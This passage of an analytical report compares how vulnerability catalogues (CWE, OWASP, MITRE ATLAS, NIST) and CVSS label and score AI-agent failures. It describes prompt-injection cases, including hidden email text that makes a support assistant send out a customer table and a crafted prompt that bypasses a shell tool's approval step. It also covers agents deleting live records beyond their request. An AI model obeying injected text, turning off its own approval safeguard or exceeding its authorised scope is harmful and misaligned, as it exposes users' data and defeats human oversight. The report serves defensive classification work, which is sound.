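CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", applies when a product uses a generative AI component whose outputs nobody can directly control, but does not adequately check those outputs against the intended security, content or privacy policy. MITRE added it in CWE 4.15, in July 2024, according to Cisco, whose subsidiary Robust Intelligence helps lead the CWE AI Working Group.

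This definition does not require an attacker, so it can apply to a model that produces a destructive command by mistake. It is also very broad, because some check could have stopped almost any harmful output. When MITRE introduced the entry, it discouraged analysts from citing it for real vulnerabilities and suggested older entries, such as command injection and code injection, for many cases. An analyst should first ask whether the product has a more familiar flaw. For example, a product that puts a model's answer on a web page without making any embedded code harmless has a cross-site scripting weakness (CWE-79).

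Testing for unchecked output can be easier than testing for prompt injection. A tester can feed a saved dangerous command directly to the code that handles the model's output, without first getting the model to produce it. The result does not depend on chance, but the test cannot show how often the model would produce that command.

According to the CWE Program, MITRE added CWE-1434, on insecure inference parameters, in version 4.18 (September 2025). Inference parameters are settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text. A product has this weakness if its settings produce an "unacceptably high rate" of erroneous or unexpected outputs. MITRE gives no number, so the analyst must decide what rate is acceptable for the product. An older entry, CWE-1039, covers recognition systems that fail to handle inputs altered to mislead them, such as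 doctored images.

In April 2026 MITRE gathered these four AI-specific entries and 13 general ones into a single view. MITRE acknowledges in the view's notes that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses that make them possible. It also observes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from mistakes found in most kinds of software.

CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new. According to MITRE, an entry's explanation of how a mistake arises or how to detect it can now refer to stages of AI development, which do not always match those of ordinary software. MITRE can now also mark two entries as overlapping and note how they differ. This could help with the ambiguous cases below, although an analyst would still have to choose between the entries or cite both.

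### The older entries that compete with them

Before 2024, an analyst had to describe AI failures with entries written for other software, and many still do. Those most relevant to agents are:

| Entry | The mistake | How it can arise in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-77, command injection | The product lets outside input alter a command | An email changes the tool call that the model produces |
| CWE-94, code injection | The product lets outside input alter code that it will run | The software runs a program that the model wrote after reading a malicious file |
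| CWE-89, SQL injection | The product lets outside input alter a database query | The model turns a user's request into a harmful query |
| CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information | An unauthorised party receives data (discouraged as a label) | An answer contains someone else's address |
| CWE-250, unnecessary privileges | The product operates with more permissions than it needs | The assistant's account can delete tables |
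| CWE-862, missing authorization | The product never checks whether the actor may do this | Nobody checks whether a customer may see a row |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | The product makes that check but gets it wrong | The software treats a matching surname as proof of identity |

MITRE's AI view includes command injection, code injection, unnecessary privileges and missing authorization, but not the other three entries. Analysts can still use those three where they fit, because the view is only a guide.

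An old label such as SQL injection can be correct and still omit something important. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework that connects language models to data. A model wrote SQL queries, and the software ran them directly in a SQLite database. A malicious request could make the model write an ATTACH DATABASE command, which can create files on the machine.

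In ordinary SQL injection, a programmer writes most of the query and can keep the visitor's input separate from it. Here the model writes the whole query, so there is no fixed part to protect. Ma and colleagues had an AI repair tool try to fix the flaw. It blocked dangerous keywords, but the filter also rejected harmless queries that used a name like "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's permission mechanism, which refuses the dangerous action and still allows legitimate reads. Both repairs address SQL injection, but an engineer needs to know that a model wrote the query to see why the second is better.

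### How two analysts could classify the support assistant

In variant A, a hidden passage in a stranger's email makes the support assistant send out the customer table. An analyst looking for the first mistake would probably choose CWE-1427, because the connecting software put the email into the prompt in a way that let it act as an instruction. A second analyst might remember MITRE's warning about indirect prompt injection and also doubt that any way of writing the prompt would reliably prevent the attack. If she saw the real mistake as the software's failure to check the export before sending it, she could choose CWE-1426 or missing authorization.

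A root cause is usually something that someone could have done differently to prevent the failure, and in this case several people could have prevented it. The two analysts agree about every event in the attack but disagree about where the fix belongs. If a safe product needs both fixes, they could reasonably cite both entries as a chain. They might add CWE-250 if the connecting software itself requested such broad database access, but if the company's administrator chose it, the mistake is in the deployment.

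CWE-1427 fits variant B poorly because the prompt contains no hostile text. The assistant deletes live records while tidying the database after an ordinary request from an authorised employee. One analyst would choose CWE-1426 because the software passed a destructive command to the database without checking it against the company's intentions. Another would choose the weakness for unnecessary privileges because an assistant that answers support mail does not need to delete tables. CWE-1434 would also be a candidate if an unusually high temperature setting had often caused the model to produce wrong commands.

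Variant C, where a customer receives another customer's address, is mainly a case of missing authorization, because the software doesn't check whether the customer may see the row. If the software matches the surname to verify who is asking, the check exists but is wrong, and CWE-863 fits better. An analyst could also justify CWE-1426, since its definition includes outputs that violate a privacy policy. But a filter on the answer would have to identify whose address it contained, while a restriction on the query would keep the row from reaching the model.

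CWE can describe all three variants, even though only variant A is a strong candidate for a CVE identifier. The company's engineers can use CWE entries in their internal records or in a design review without disputes about whether the failure counts as a vulnerability.

### Two records that cite CWE-1427

GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems with it, published CVE-2024-3303 on 13 February 2025. The record appears in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. In its one-sentence description, GitLab says an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a discussion of a bug or task). The flaw affected versions from 16.0 onwards, and GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.

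The CVE identifier was reserved in April 2024, seven months before CWE-1427 existed. GitLab could cite the new entry only because it published the record after the entry was added. If GitLab had published that summer, it would have had to use an older entry, and a search for CWE-1427 today might not return the case.

The record does not name the AI feature or the model, or explain how the attacker's text reached the prompt. It links to GitLab's internal discussion and to the finder's report on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay researchers for reporting flaws, but readers need permission to open either one. According to the scoring fields, the attacker needed a low-privilege account, and another person had to do something for the attack to work. This suggests that the attacker planted text for another user's assistant to read, which would make the injection indirect. If so, GitLab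 chose a label that MITRE warns may not fit.

An authorization entry might also have been defensible, because the attacker obtained an issue he was not entitled to read. But if the other user was entitled to read it, GitLab's permission check could have worked correctly when the assistant opened the issue on that user's behalf. The failure would then have come later, when the assistant passed the contents on. The public record does not show which happened. A later GitLab record, CVE-2026-15077, at least identifies AI-assisted code review as the affected feature. It also cites CWE-1427, although GitLab describes the result as access to information from unauthorized projects.

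Amazon's CVE-2026-18733, published on 3 August 2026, concerns versions before 0.8.0 of Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for AI agents. One of these tools is meant to require a person's approval before it runs a command in the operating system's shell. A crafted prompt could bypass this approval by setting the tool's non_interactive parameter to true, which might let a remote attacker run any command on the agent's host machine.

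Amazon cited CWE-1427 as the weakness and command injection as the attack pattern. These classifications explain how an attacker gets the model to produce the dangerous tool call. But the model could also switch off a safeguard meant to restrain it, which looks like a mistake in the tool. An older entry, CWE-807, covers this error: a product bases a security decision on input that an untrusted party can change. If the tool had ignored the model's choice of non_interactive, an injected command would still have needed a person's approval.

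The choice of CWE entry affects what other developers learn from the record. CWE-1427 directs them to the prompt, where they can make an attack less likely but have trouble ruling it out, while CWE-807 directs them to a parameter that ordinary code can control. CWE-807 also covers a model setting non_interactive by accident, without any injection, as might happen in a failure like variant B. Amazon could have cited both entries. The record does name the parameter and link to a security bulletin and a GitHub advisory, so a reader can still trace the problem to the parameter.

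CISA assessed both flaws shortly after publication and recorded no known exploitation. The records therefore describe possible attacks, with no evidence of a victim.

### How many records cite the entry

In October 2026, almost two years after the CWE-1427 entry appeared, GCVE listed 19 CVE Records that cited it. At least four came from Salesforce and two from GitLab. With so few records, one vendor's decision to adopt the label can noticeably change the count.

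The records also cover rather different problems. In the coding tool Windsurf, an attacker could put instructions in a file's name, which Windsurf then appended to the user's prompt. This closely matches MITRE's definition. In a record for the Millie chatbot, a user phrases questions to bypass the bot's restrictions and obtain prohibited information. This resembles a jailbreak, for which MITRE advises that another entry may be more suitable.

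CNAs chose this label in 19 records, but there are certainly more prompt injection flaws than that. Some CNAs cite the parent entry, command injection, or describe what the injected text caused, such as code execution. Others may leave the field empty, as MITRE did in its original record for MOVEit. Many attacks on AI products never receive a CVE identifier.

Inconsistent labeling also affects MITRE's annual ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses, which combines how often CVE Records cite an entry with the average severity of those flaws. According to MITRE, the 2025 ranking uses the entries that CNAs cited and no longer converts them to a smaller standard set. If half of all prompt injection records cite CWE-1427 and the rest cite command or code injection, prompt injection will seem rarer than it is, and the older entries will seem more common.

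### What studies of filed vulnerabilities found

Researchers who want a fuller count have to read the records or have software read them. Maugeri used two AI agents, one to propose a classification for each CVE and the other to criticise it. Two-thirds of his AI-related records were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, meaning the software and other components used to build AI products. The remaining third, roughly 670 records or 0.52 per cent of the 128,000, concerned adversarial attacks on AI itself, and these became more common from 2024.

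Classification errors matter because the share is so small. If the system had wrongly marked 0.5 per cent of the ordinary records as adversarial, it would have added about 630 false cases, nearly as many as it reported in total. Maugeri also found that some types of attack in a NIST classification were poorly represented, and called for more detailed CVE descriptions. Such a system may have very little text to classify, as with the single sentence in GitLab's 2025 record.

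*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower sample of 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, found by searching for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". These advisories affected 133 packages. The researchers judged that 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, 16 were common supporting software, such as databases used in AI systems, and 33 had little to do with language models.

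Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 citations, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Cross-site scripting, path traversal (in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder) and flaws that let an attacker exhaust a system's resources were also common. The researchers then examined a random sample of 100 advisories from the first two groups of packages. They found no weakness specific to language models and concluded that these packages mostly inherit conventional flaws.

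This supports NVIDIA's view that AI products mainly suffer from ordinary software bugs, but the CWE labels came from the advisories and may not show how an attack worked. If the people who filed an advisory described a prompt injection as command injection, the flaw would look like an ordinary bug. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, was available throughout the period but was not among the ten most common entries, the last of which had 11 citations. That could be because such flaws were rare or because few people used the new label. Shifat and colleagues note that GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model was involved.

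Ma and colleagues set out to isolate that involvement. From three databases, they collected 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components on Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. Five security researchers reconstructed how each attack worked, labelling every case independently before resolving their disagreements. They counted a vulnerability as "LLM-in-the-loop" only if exploiting it required some action by a language model, and excluded cases with too little evidence.

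Only 41 vulnerabilities qualified. Another 75 were in software that uses language models, but attackers could exploit them without involving the model. Of the 41, 27 (65.9 per cent) had one of four injection or execution labels: code injection, SQL injection, command injection or the general injection entry, CWE-74. The other 75 looked more like conventional software flaws, with more path traversal and resource exhaustion.

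The researchers also sorted the 41 by what the model did. In 20 cases it produced code or an expression that the software ran. In seven it produced a database query, and in seven more it chose a tool or supplied the details of a tool call. In the remaining seven, the software displayed the model's output unsafely or passed it to another program. CWE does not record these differences, because the label "code injection" can apply to a flaw whether or not a model wrote the code.

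A vulnerability with a conventional CWE label may still need more than a routine repair. The correct patches for the 41 vulnerabilities changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the other 75. All of the changes for the first group concerned the boundary between the model and the rest of the software.

Most of the apparent disagreement between the two 2026 studies comes from what they sampled. Shifat and colleagues chose advisories by keyword and then sorted packages, so an ordinary file-handling bug in an AI package counts. Ma and colleagues kept only vulnerabilities exploited through a model. The four labels that made up 65.9 per cent of Ma and colleagues' cases can account for at most 23 per cent of Shifat and colleagues' 295 advisories.

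Sampling alone could produce a gap of that size. If a fifth of Shifat's advisories involved a model and had the four labels as often as Ma's 41 cases did, and 10 per cent of the rest had them, the overall share would be about 21 per cent. A fifth is plausible because the annotators found that prompt injection played a part in 18 of the 100 advisories they examined, but the 10 per cent is a guess.

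Ma and colleagues also defined their subject in a way that favours injection. They looked for attacks in which a model's output or decision reached a sensitive operation, such as running code or querying a database, and CWE generally classes such attacks as injection. There were only 41 cases, so classifying a few of them differently would shift the percentages. The 65.9 per cent figure describes this group reasonably well but is a poor estimate of how AI systems fail in general.

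The remaining difference, after allowing for sampling, is in what the researchers mean by a new kind of weakness. Shifat and colleagues mean a coding mistake that existing CWE entries cannot describe, and they found none. Ma and colleagues look for new ways that familiar mistakes can become dangerous, and they found several. These conclusions are compatible, and both teams think CWE labels leave out the model's part in the attack.

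Neither study provides much evidence about variants B and C, because both used published flaws in open-source software. They therefore largely exclude hosted products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and privately built systems like the support assistant. Failures that nobody exploited seldom enter these databases, even when they delete a company's records or send a customer the wrong address.

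## How OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST name tool misuse and data leakage

A CWE entry describes a mistake in a product. Analysts can use other catalogues to record how an attacker proceeded or what danger an agent posed to the company using it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of risks. MITRE ATLAS catalogues what attackers do to AI systems, and NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

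Each catalogue describes Variant A differently. In this variant, hidden text in a stranger's email makes the support assistant send out the customer table. A CWE entry would cover how the connecting software built the prompt, and an OWASP entry would cover the danger of giving the assistant so much access and freedom. ATLAS has entries for the stranger's individual steps, while NIST classifies the attack mainly by the stranger's goal. None of these catalogues lists individual events, so an entry can apply to many failures or to none.

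### Risks in applications built on language models

OWASP has one list for applications built on language models and another for agents. The first, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, had a new edition in August 2026. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives its entries in this order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in how an application stores and searches text as vectors, and improper handling of the model's output. Variant A involves the first three, which differ in kind. Prompt injection is an attack, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a condition that exists before anything goes wrong.

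Tool misuse belongs mainly under OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, defined as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The triggers include poorly written but harmless prompts as well as injected ones. OWASP attributes the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. All three may apply in variant B, where the assistant deletes live records while tidying the database. It has a tool that can delete tables, an account that allows this, and no need to ask anyone first. OWASP uses "vulnerability" more loosely than the CVE rules do, since it doesn't require a particular product to be at fault or anyone to be able to exploit the problem.

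Data leakage falls under OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, which covers applications that expose personal details, confidential business data or a model's own secrets through their output. Google's Android Developers guide *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* distinguishes between a model repeating something from its training data and a model revealing details it received during a session. Variants A and C are closer to the second case, because the customer rows came from the company's database while the assistant was working, so retraining the model would not remove them.

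The 2026 edition also replaces the entry on system prompt leakage with a broader one, hidden context exposure. According to Real Python, this entry covers any context not meant for the user that an attacker can read back. That could include database rows in a prompt, so an analyst might file the deliberate theft of those rows under either hidden context exposure or sensitive information disclosure. Variant C, where a customer receives someone else's address by accident, fits sensitive information disclosure better because there is no attacker.

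OWASP's numbers follow its ranking, so they change between editions, unlike CWE numbers, which stay with their entries. Excessive agency was LLM06 in 2025 and is now LLM03, while LLM06 now refers to unbounded consumption (excessive use of resources). An internal report marked only "LLM06" could therefore mean either.

The ranking is partly a matter of opinion. OWASP (2026) tested its contributors' views against thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners' views closely matched the evidence on sensitive information disclosure but not on prompt injection, which still kept first place.

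### Where the agentic categories meet

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Four of them could apply to the support assistant. The definitions below come from TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, except for ASI10, which comes from *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* by the security company Astrix. The rules beside them are from Kumar and colleagues, who wrote them for applying the list to the Agent Incident Registry.

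| Entry | The risk in brief | Evidence the registry requires |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes an agent's objectives or decisions | An attacker's instructions or content redirected the agent |
| ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | An agent misuses a legitimate tool because of an ambiguous prompt, excessive privileges or poisoned input | The agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but stayed within its granted privileges |
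| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | An agent unintentionally reuses, escalates or leaks credentials or access that it inherited | Someone or something abused delegation, credentials, authorisation, identity or inherited privileges |
| ASI10, rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its intended behaviour | The agent behaved harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope |

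Variant A meets the rules for both ASI01 and ASI02. The stranger's email redirected the assistant, which then used its email tool unsafely but within its privileges. A registry record can have several codes, with the dominant one listed first. Here that would be ASI01, because the hijack led to the unsafe tool use.

It is less clear whether variant A also belongs under ASI03. The assistant never exceeded its account's permissions, which points to ASI02 alone. But the stranger had no right to read the customer table and got its data through the assistant's access, which an analyst could reasonably call abuse of an inherited privilege.

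The same question arises in Variant C, which has no attacker. The assistant used the company's authority to answer a customer who had far less authority, so ASI03 describes the failure well, provided that "abuse" includes accidents. The word "unintentionally" in TechRepublic's summary suggests that it does. A second analyst could choose ASI02, arguing that searching by surname was an unsafe way to use a legitimate tool. The agentic list has no separate entry for data leakage, so a reader could not learn from either code that personal data had leaked.

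Variant B fits ASI02 most easily. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a security vendor's guide to the list, explains that this risk can come from an attacker's input or from the agent's own incorrect reasoning. The case for ASI10 depends on what "authorised scope" means. The database account allowed the deletion, but the employee had asked the agent to delete only old test tables. If scope means the user's request, any agent that exceeds that request is rogue, and ASI10 would cover many cases meant for ASI02. It seems better to keep ASI10 for agents that depart from their purpose more seriously than by making one mistaken deletion.

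The Replit case is harder because that agent had reportedly been told repeatedly not to change anything. An ASI10 label also doesn't show whether an attacker was involved, because the registry's rule includes agents operated by an adversary.

### Attackers in ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks. Both list tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or taking data out, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. The closest technique to tool misuse is AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), in which an adversary with access to an agent uses it to call its connected tools.

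Two ATLAS techniques cover the kinds of data leakage discussed here. In LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057), an adversary crafts prompts that make a model reveal private information, which may come from training data, connected sources or other users. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), which MITRE added in autumn 2025, covers data leaving through an agent's tool, for example in an email. Variant A ends in almost exactly this way, after an indirect prompt injection, which has its own entry.

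In the current edition of NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues group attacks on generative AI by the attacker's objective: making the system unavailable, corrupting its outputs, compromising privacy or enabling misuse. "Misuse" here means getting round the owner's restrictions on how people may use the system, such as those against harmful outputs. Tool misuse is a different problem and has no separate entry. The nearest entry is indirect prompt injection, which an attacker can use to hijack an agent. The entry on compromising connected resources covers data leakage in which injected instructions make a system disclose private data from a connected resource, as in variant A.

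Neither catalogue has a place for variants B and C. An ATLAS technique is something an adversary does, and AI 100-2 is about attacks. NIST deals with accidental harm in other documents, such as its risk management framework. An analyst could label variant B as AI Agent Tool Invocation because the assistant did invoke a tool. But that label would imply an attacker, and the company's security team might waste time looking for one.

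In variant C, the ATLAS classification depends on what the customer wanted. If she had given the surname hoping to learn someone else's address, this would be LLM Data Leakage, even if the assistant's settings, query and reply were identical to those in the accident.

| Variant | OWASP LLM list | OWASP agentic list | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, table sent to a stranger | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency | ASI01, ASI02, arguably ASI03 | Indirect prompt injection, tool invocation, exfiltration through a tool | Indirect prompt injection, compromising connected resources |
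| B, live records deleted | Excessive agency | ASI02 | None | None |
| C, wrong customer's address | Sensitive information disclosure, possibly excessive agency | ASI03 or ASI02 | None | None |

Cases like B and C make up a noticeable share of publicly reported incidents. Of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, 92 are safety failures that no attacker triggered, and in 82 of those the agent itself acted.

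### The agentic list applied to recorded events

Kumar and colleagues applied the agentic list to their whole registry. A record receives a code only if its source supports the mechanism in that code's rule. The rules use structured fields, such as trigger type, where possible, and titles and notes otherwise.

Of the 487 records, 451 were judged to be within the list's scope. These received 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 of them have more than one code. The other 36 records are out of scope, mostly because they concern failures of perception or planning in systems without generative AI.

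Every record in scope received at least one code, so the list appears broad enough to cover accidents as well as attacks. However, the researchers wrote the rules that produced this result, which weakens the evidence. For 175 records, nearly two in five, the codes come from the rules alone. Another 271 keep at least one code from the curator's earlier work, and the researchers overrode the rules in five cases. A second person reviewed the registry but could see the existing labels, and the researchers do not present the codes added by rule as independent human judgements. It is therefore unknown how often two analysts would agree on a boundary such as the one between ASI02 and ASI03.

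The most common code in a register may not be the greatest risk, because each record counts once under each of its codes, however many people it affected, and a record with three codes adds to three totals. Suppose a register held only the three variants, with A coded as ASI01 (goal hijack), ASI02 (tool misuse) and ASI03 (privilege abuse), B as ASI02, and C as ASI03. Tool misuse and privilege abuse would each appear twice and goal hijack once, although the hijack caused the only theft of an entire customer table.

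The counts also depend heavily on who publishes. One independent research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. If its author had studied a different kind of attack, the totals could look quite different even if agents behaved the same way. The number of agents that ran without trouble is also unknown, so even a perfect count of disclosed failures would not give a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues therefore use the codes to find similar cases and to check which mechanisms a safety test leaves out. OWASP probably faces some of the same difficulties when it uses incidents to adjust its 2026 ranking.

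Academic research also rarely covers tool misuse. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that only four (4.7 per cent) concerned flaws in an agent's actions, while 66 per cent concerned attacks through its inputs, such as prompt injection.

### Three kinds of leak from data agents

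Sensitive information disclosure covers leaks with very different causes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, studied agents that answer questions by querying databases and analysing the results. They identified eight vulnerabilities and designed 14 techniques to exploit them, with 25 test attacks per technique. They ran the attacks on four open-source agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent, then repeated them on one of the open-source agents with three other models. The BigQuery agent could not run three of the techniques, which left 3,075 tests.

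Three of the eight vulnerabilities mainly concern leakage. The first is a shared database account with more access than most users should have. Because the account is shared, the database cannot distinguish one user from another. The catalogues cover this flaw well. It fits ASI03 and is also a case of excessive permissions, which OWASP lists as a cause of excessive agency. The support assistant in variant C has the same flaw, although the customer in that variant asks an innocent question.

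The second is what Wang and colleagues call policy forgetting. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the results that accumulate during a long session can crowd out the rules it received at the start. The agent may then return records it refused to show earlier. Sensitive information disclosure describes the result, but no entry describes the cause well. Prompt injection is a poor fit because ordinary analytical questions can fill up the session. ASI01 applies only if steering an agent this way counts as redirecting it.

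The third arises when permitted answers together reveal something forbidden. For example, two totals may each be harmless, but if they cover the same people except for one, the difference is that person's figure. No single query breaks a rule, so an analyst looking for an improper action will not find one. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, identifies the potential for harm from combined authorised actions as a general feature of agents. ASI02 is probably the closest agentic entry, and Akto recommends monitoring for sequences of tool calls that look legitimate individually but together have an unauthorised result. NIST AI 100-2 includes attacks that reconstruct individual records from aggregate information, but mainly in connection with a model's training data.

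| Attack | Open-source agents | BigQuery | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long session weakens the agent's rules | 0–64% | 24% | 0% |
| The user combines permitted answers | 8–44% | 12% | 0% |
| The agent combines them itself for one broad request | 20–40% | 12% | 4% |

Wang and colleagues ran the attacks, and these figures are the shares that succeeded. The researchers counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single response. Each figure comes from only 25 tests, so the 4 per cent for Databricks represents one success. DataInterpreter, one of the open-source agents, often failed to connect its task to the database, so its low scores are weak evidence about its defences. Databricks blocked most attempts of these kinds and often cited a policy when refusing.

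Changing the model reduced leaks but did not end them. In the open-source agent DB-GPT, attacks that combined permitted answers succeeded 44 per cent of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16 to 32 per cent with the three other models. This suggests that the surrounding system needs its own limits on what it discloses.

The three vulnerabilities need different fixes. The company could tie each request to the user's own permissions, keep the rules in the model's context throughout the session, or track how much the agent has disclosed in total. An engineer reading a record that contains only "sensitive information disclosure" would not know which of these measures was missing. Chu similarly criticises taxonomies organised by type of attack because they do not show which component needs protection.

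### Links between the catalogues

Readers who find a failure in one framework can often look up its counterparts in others. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and documents from NIST. According to pkgstats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, one of the source lists is a separate OWASP list of 21 data security risks. The 2026 LLM list has its own mappings, including to CWE, ATLAS and the agentic list. A link to "NIST" needs checking because it could mean more than one document. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names NIST AI 600-1, a profile of generative AI risks, not AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks.

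Linked entries may also cover different things. OWASP's 2025 page on sensitive information disclosure linked to three ATLAS techniques: working out whether a record was in the training data, reconstructing training data from a model, and copying the model itself. None covers rows that an agent has just fetched from a database, as in variants A and C. LLM Data Leakage would have been a closer match for deliberate theft of such rows.

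Ogbanufe and Agrawal compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's LLM list and found substantial but uneven agreement. Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the case studies. The OWASP list did not cover what attackers do to prepare, which is understandable in a list meant for developers. They also found vulnerabilities specific to particular kinds of input or output, such as images or sound, that the two catalogues did not cover equally.

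Other links are missing altogether. MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques, includes CWE-1427, the weakness behind many prompt injections. In early September 2026, it listed no related defences or attacks for that entry. An engineer who follows GitLab's or Amazon's CVE Record to CWE-1427 would have to look elsewhere for defences, such as CWE's own advice or OWASP's guides.

OWASP's crosswalk also links the agentic list to ATLAS, but more links would not solve the problem of failures without an attacker. If an analyst follows such a link from ASI02 to a technique for abusing an agent's tools, the technique will be correct for variant A but will wrongly imply that variant B involved an attacker.

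## How severity is scored

A CVE Record usually includes a severity score, and companies with thousands of unpatched flaws often use it to decide which to fix first. Most of these scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the formula that gave the MOVEit flaw its score of 9.8. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns CVSS and publishes its rules. The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", which also depends on factors such as how many companies use the product and whether anyone is attacking it.

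### The base metrics and the formula

In CVSS version 3.1, which Microsoft used for EchoLeak, an analyst describes a flaw with eight base metrics. Seven of them have a numerical constant for each possible value, and the eighth, Scope, determines which version of the scoring formula applies.

| Metric | What the analyst judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How far away the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
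| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for the last two if scope changes) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary | Unchanged, Changed |
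| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation. The three losses first combine into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS, if scope is unchanged

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵, if scope changes

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

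The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope changes. The analyst rounds it up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 to 10 are Critical.

FIRST's working group chose the constants only to make the scores fit its own judgments of severity. It sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then adjusted the formula with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche until the scores roughly matched those levels. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination of metrics that it considered High can score from 6.6 to 9.3.

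### EchoLeak's two scores

Analysts write the values they choose as a short string called a vector. In GCVE's (2025) copy of the record, Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak has Network for Attack Vector, Low for Attack Complexity, and None for both Privileges Required and User Interaction. This means a remote attacker can succeed easily, without an account or any action by a user. The other values mean that the harm crosses a security boundary, with a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and no loss of availability.

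ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568

Impact = 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368¹⁵ ≈ 4.72

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) ≈ 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

That makes the flaw Critical. NIST's analysts gave it 7.5 in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which is only High. They agreed with Microsoft on every metric except Scope, which they marked as unchanged, and Integrity, for which they recorded no loss.

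| | Integrity: None | Integrity: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: Unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope: Changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Adding the change of scope to NIST's vector raises the score by 1.1 points, and adding the loss of integrity raises it by 0.7. Neither change alone makes the flaw Critical.

The record gives no reason for either choice, but both are defensible. Scope changes when a flaw in one component harms another component controlled by a different security authority, such as a separate application with its own access rules. Microsoft may have regarded an employee's mail and files as outside Copilot's authority, while NIST may have seen Microsoft 365 as a single system. NIST probably based its integrity score on the public description alone, which mentions only the disclosure of information. Microsoft knew that the attacker's text also altered Copilot's answers.

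Microsoft's vector also includes three temporal metrics, which adjust the score for circumstances that change over time. Microsoft recorded that no working exploit code was available, that an official fix existed and that it had confirmed the flaw. The corresponding constants, 0.91, 0.95 and 1, reduce the base score of 9.3 to 8.1. The record displays only the base score, although by Microsoft's assessment EchoLeak was no longer Critical on the day it became public.

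### What the formula leaves out

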